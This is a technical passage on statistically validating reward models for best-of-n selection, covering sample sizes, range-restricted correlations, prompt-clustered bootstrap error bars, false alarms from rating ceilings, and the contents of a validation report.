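The usual target is 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. Cohen's *A Power Primer* lists the sample sizes needed to reach that target for eight common tests, including a comparison of two independent correlations. The figures here also assume a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, counting differences in either direction.

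If the prediction of 0.38 were known exactly, telling it from 0.25 would take about 380 rated winners. Telling apart the corresponding pairwise accuracies, 62 and 58 per cent, takes about 1,000 independent pairs. Accuracy requires more data because it records only which answer won, not by how much.

In practice, the developer also has to estimate the prediction from a sample, so with equal numbers of typical outputs and winners, they need about 530 of each. Treating the two correlations as unrelated would require about 750 of each. The restriction formula requires fewer because it shrinks the error in the correlation on typical outputs when converting it into a prediction for the winners.

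The choice of n matters more than any of these refinements. The next table gives the number of rated winners needed to detect the fault in the flat-topped reward model, again assuming the prediction is exact.

| Draws per winner (n) | Winners needed, comparing correlations | Winners needed, comparing mean ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | Millions |
| 16 | 340 | 2,700 |
| 64 | 100 | 140 |
| 256 | 100 | 25 |

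A developer who plans to use best-of-16 should therefore also have some best-of-64 or best-of-256 winners rated. These take more compute to generate but no more effort to rate, and detecting the fault in them takes far fewer ratings. A fault that appears only at n = 256 may not matter to someone who stops at 16, but it is a warning against raising n later.

Psychologists have long known that validation studies need more people when the sample has been selected. In the running example, showing that the correlation is above zero takes about 20 typical outputs, or about 50 best-of-16 winners. *Corrected Formulas for Computing Sample Sizes Under Indirect Range Restriction* (1985) reports that in most cases studies need substantially fewer people under indirect selection than under direct selection, though more than earlier calculations had suggested.

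Many employers' own studies were still too small. Schmidt et al. (1993) argue that personnel psychologists had mistaken random variation for real differences between workplaces, because sampling error alone makes validities vary widely in small studies. They add that significance tests don't solve this problem. With 70 rated winners and an observed correlation of 0.38, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.16 to 0.56. That is too wide to distinguish the straight reward model from the flat-topped one, and a developer who compared two versions of a reward model this way could easily see a large difference that isn't there.

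### Prompts, error bars and repeated looks

These sample sizes assume independent ratings, but answers to the same prompt share a baseline. If the developer removes this baseline by subtracting each prompt's average, four winners per prompt provide only three independent comparisons. The developer then needs about 500 winners instead of 380, spread over 125 prompts.

Using different prompts for the typical outputs and the winners wastes even more. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer data, 26 per cent of the variance in ratings is between prompts. At that level, four ratings on one prompt give only about as much information as 2.2 independent ratings for estimating an overall average. If both groups use the same prompts, most of this variation cancels out of the comparison.

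The simplest way to get error bars that account for all this is the bootstrap. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the ratings for each prompt together, repeats the whole analysis and records how much the result varies. Kennet-Cohen, Kleper and Turvall (*Two approaches for computing standard errors and confidence intervals for correlations*) tested the bootstrap on corrected correlations under indirect selection and found it generally accurate for both normal and non-normal data, and usually better than a formula. But Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, so the method suits 125 prompts but not 30.

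Resampling answers from a fixed pool is not a substitute, because it understates the true variation. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which points out this problem, generated 50 images per prompt and drew 200 random subsets of each size n to put error bars on a best-of-n curve. At n = 50, where selection is strongest, every subset is the whole pool, so the error bar is zero regardless of the true variation.

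Repeated testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. A developer who tests after every 100 ratings, up to 500, and stops at the first significant result has about a 14 per cent chance of finding a decline that doesn't exist, instead of 5 per cent. Testing each of five checkpoints separately gives about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The developer can fix the number of ratings in advance or use a stricter threshold for each test, such as 1 per cent for five tests. To address this problem for best-of-n curves, Gui and colleagues used simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the values of n being compared together.

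### False alarms

A rating scale with a ceiling can make a sound reward model appear to lose accuracy at high scores. Suppose raters in the running example can't give a rating more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. About 7 per cent of typical outputs and 30 per cent of best-of-16 winners would then receive the maximum. The slope would be 0.56 among typical outputs and about 0.42 among winners, even though the reward model still ranks the best answers as well as before. A large share of maximum ratings is the warning sign. Asking raters to compare two winners side by side avoids the ceiling.

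Scores can have a ceiling too. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, a language model judge gave all 15 answers written by language models the same score on one aspect of quality. Because the judge's scores had no variance, their correlation with human reviewers' scores was undefined. When only some scores are tied, agreement falls gradually as ties become more common. The developer should treat ties the same way in both groups, for example by counting each as half right, and report how common they are.

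Non-normal scores don't invalidate the first test if the developer measures u directly and simulates the expected accuracy. But a few extreme scores can dominate a curvature estimate. When Choi and colleagues raised 1 per cent of the scores in one dataset by eight standard deviations, the estimates of B no longer resembled the originals. Dunbar and Linn recommend plotting the data and the residuals, which would immediately reveal such outliers.

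Less consistent ratings of very good answers also lower agreement, but in the regression they widen the scatter without changing the slope.

A growing gap between best-of-n and a perfect choice also doesn't show a real decline by itself. Yano and colleagues found that this gap often widened as n increased. But it widens even with the straight reward model, from 0.71 standard deviations at n = 16 to 0.94 at n = 64, because the perfect choice also improves when there are more answers to choose from.

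### Faults these tests miss

None of the tests can detect a bias that the raters share with the reward model, because ratings will keep rising along the predicted line. Only a check against something other than the raters' opinion, such as whether the code works, can expose it.

The tests also don't show what happens under stronger selection than they include. Gui and colleagues simulated scores whose errors followed a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is hard to distinguish from a normal one. With such errors, quality must eventually fall back to average, but it was still rising at n = 512. They advise never extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool that produced it.

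A non-significant result may come from having too few ratings. Before collecting any, the developer should decide how large a decline would matter, such as a slope among the winners below two-thirds of the typical slope. If the interval for the slope excludes a decline of that size, the reward model passes. If the interval includes both that decline and no decline, the test is inconclusive.

### What a validation report should state

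Viola recommends publishing the full tables of scores and real outcomes, which would let readers calculate any of these measures for themselves. In Viola's own large comparisons, a file fixed the hypotheses and the construction of the tables before anyone read the evaluators' scores. Developers often can't publish their users' prompts, but they can still report:

- which language model and checkpoint wrote the outputs, where the prompts came from, and the largest n or the latest training checkpoint tested
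- the correlation and pairwise accuracy among typical outputs to the same prompt, with the numbers of prompts and ratings
- how the selected outputs were chosen, including any filter or editor, and the measured spread ratio
- the predicted and observed agreement among selected outputs, with an interval for the difference
- the slope, the scatter and the mean rating in each group, with a plot of ratings against scores
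- who the raters were, how many rated each output, and how well they agreed in each group
- how the analysis treated ties, and what share of outputs received the maximum rating
- the smallest decline the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, and how many times anyone looked at the results.

A correlation from selected outputs also needs a label, so that readers don't compare it with one from the full range. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a label in a table of agreement between a language model judge and a human annotator. It notes that range restriction has lowered the correlations within each band of judge scores, and it reports one of its agreement measures only for the full sample of 180.

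With the flat-topped reward model, the correlation between score and rating among 400 best-of-16 winners was 0.24 (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.33). The smaller spread of scores alone would have given 0.38. Each extra standard deviation of score went with a rating 0.37 higher among winners, compared with 0.60 among typical outputs. The winners were still 1.01 standard deviations better than typical outputs, close to the expected 1.06, but moving to best-of-64 added only 0.19 instead of the expected 0.35.
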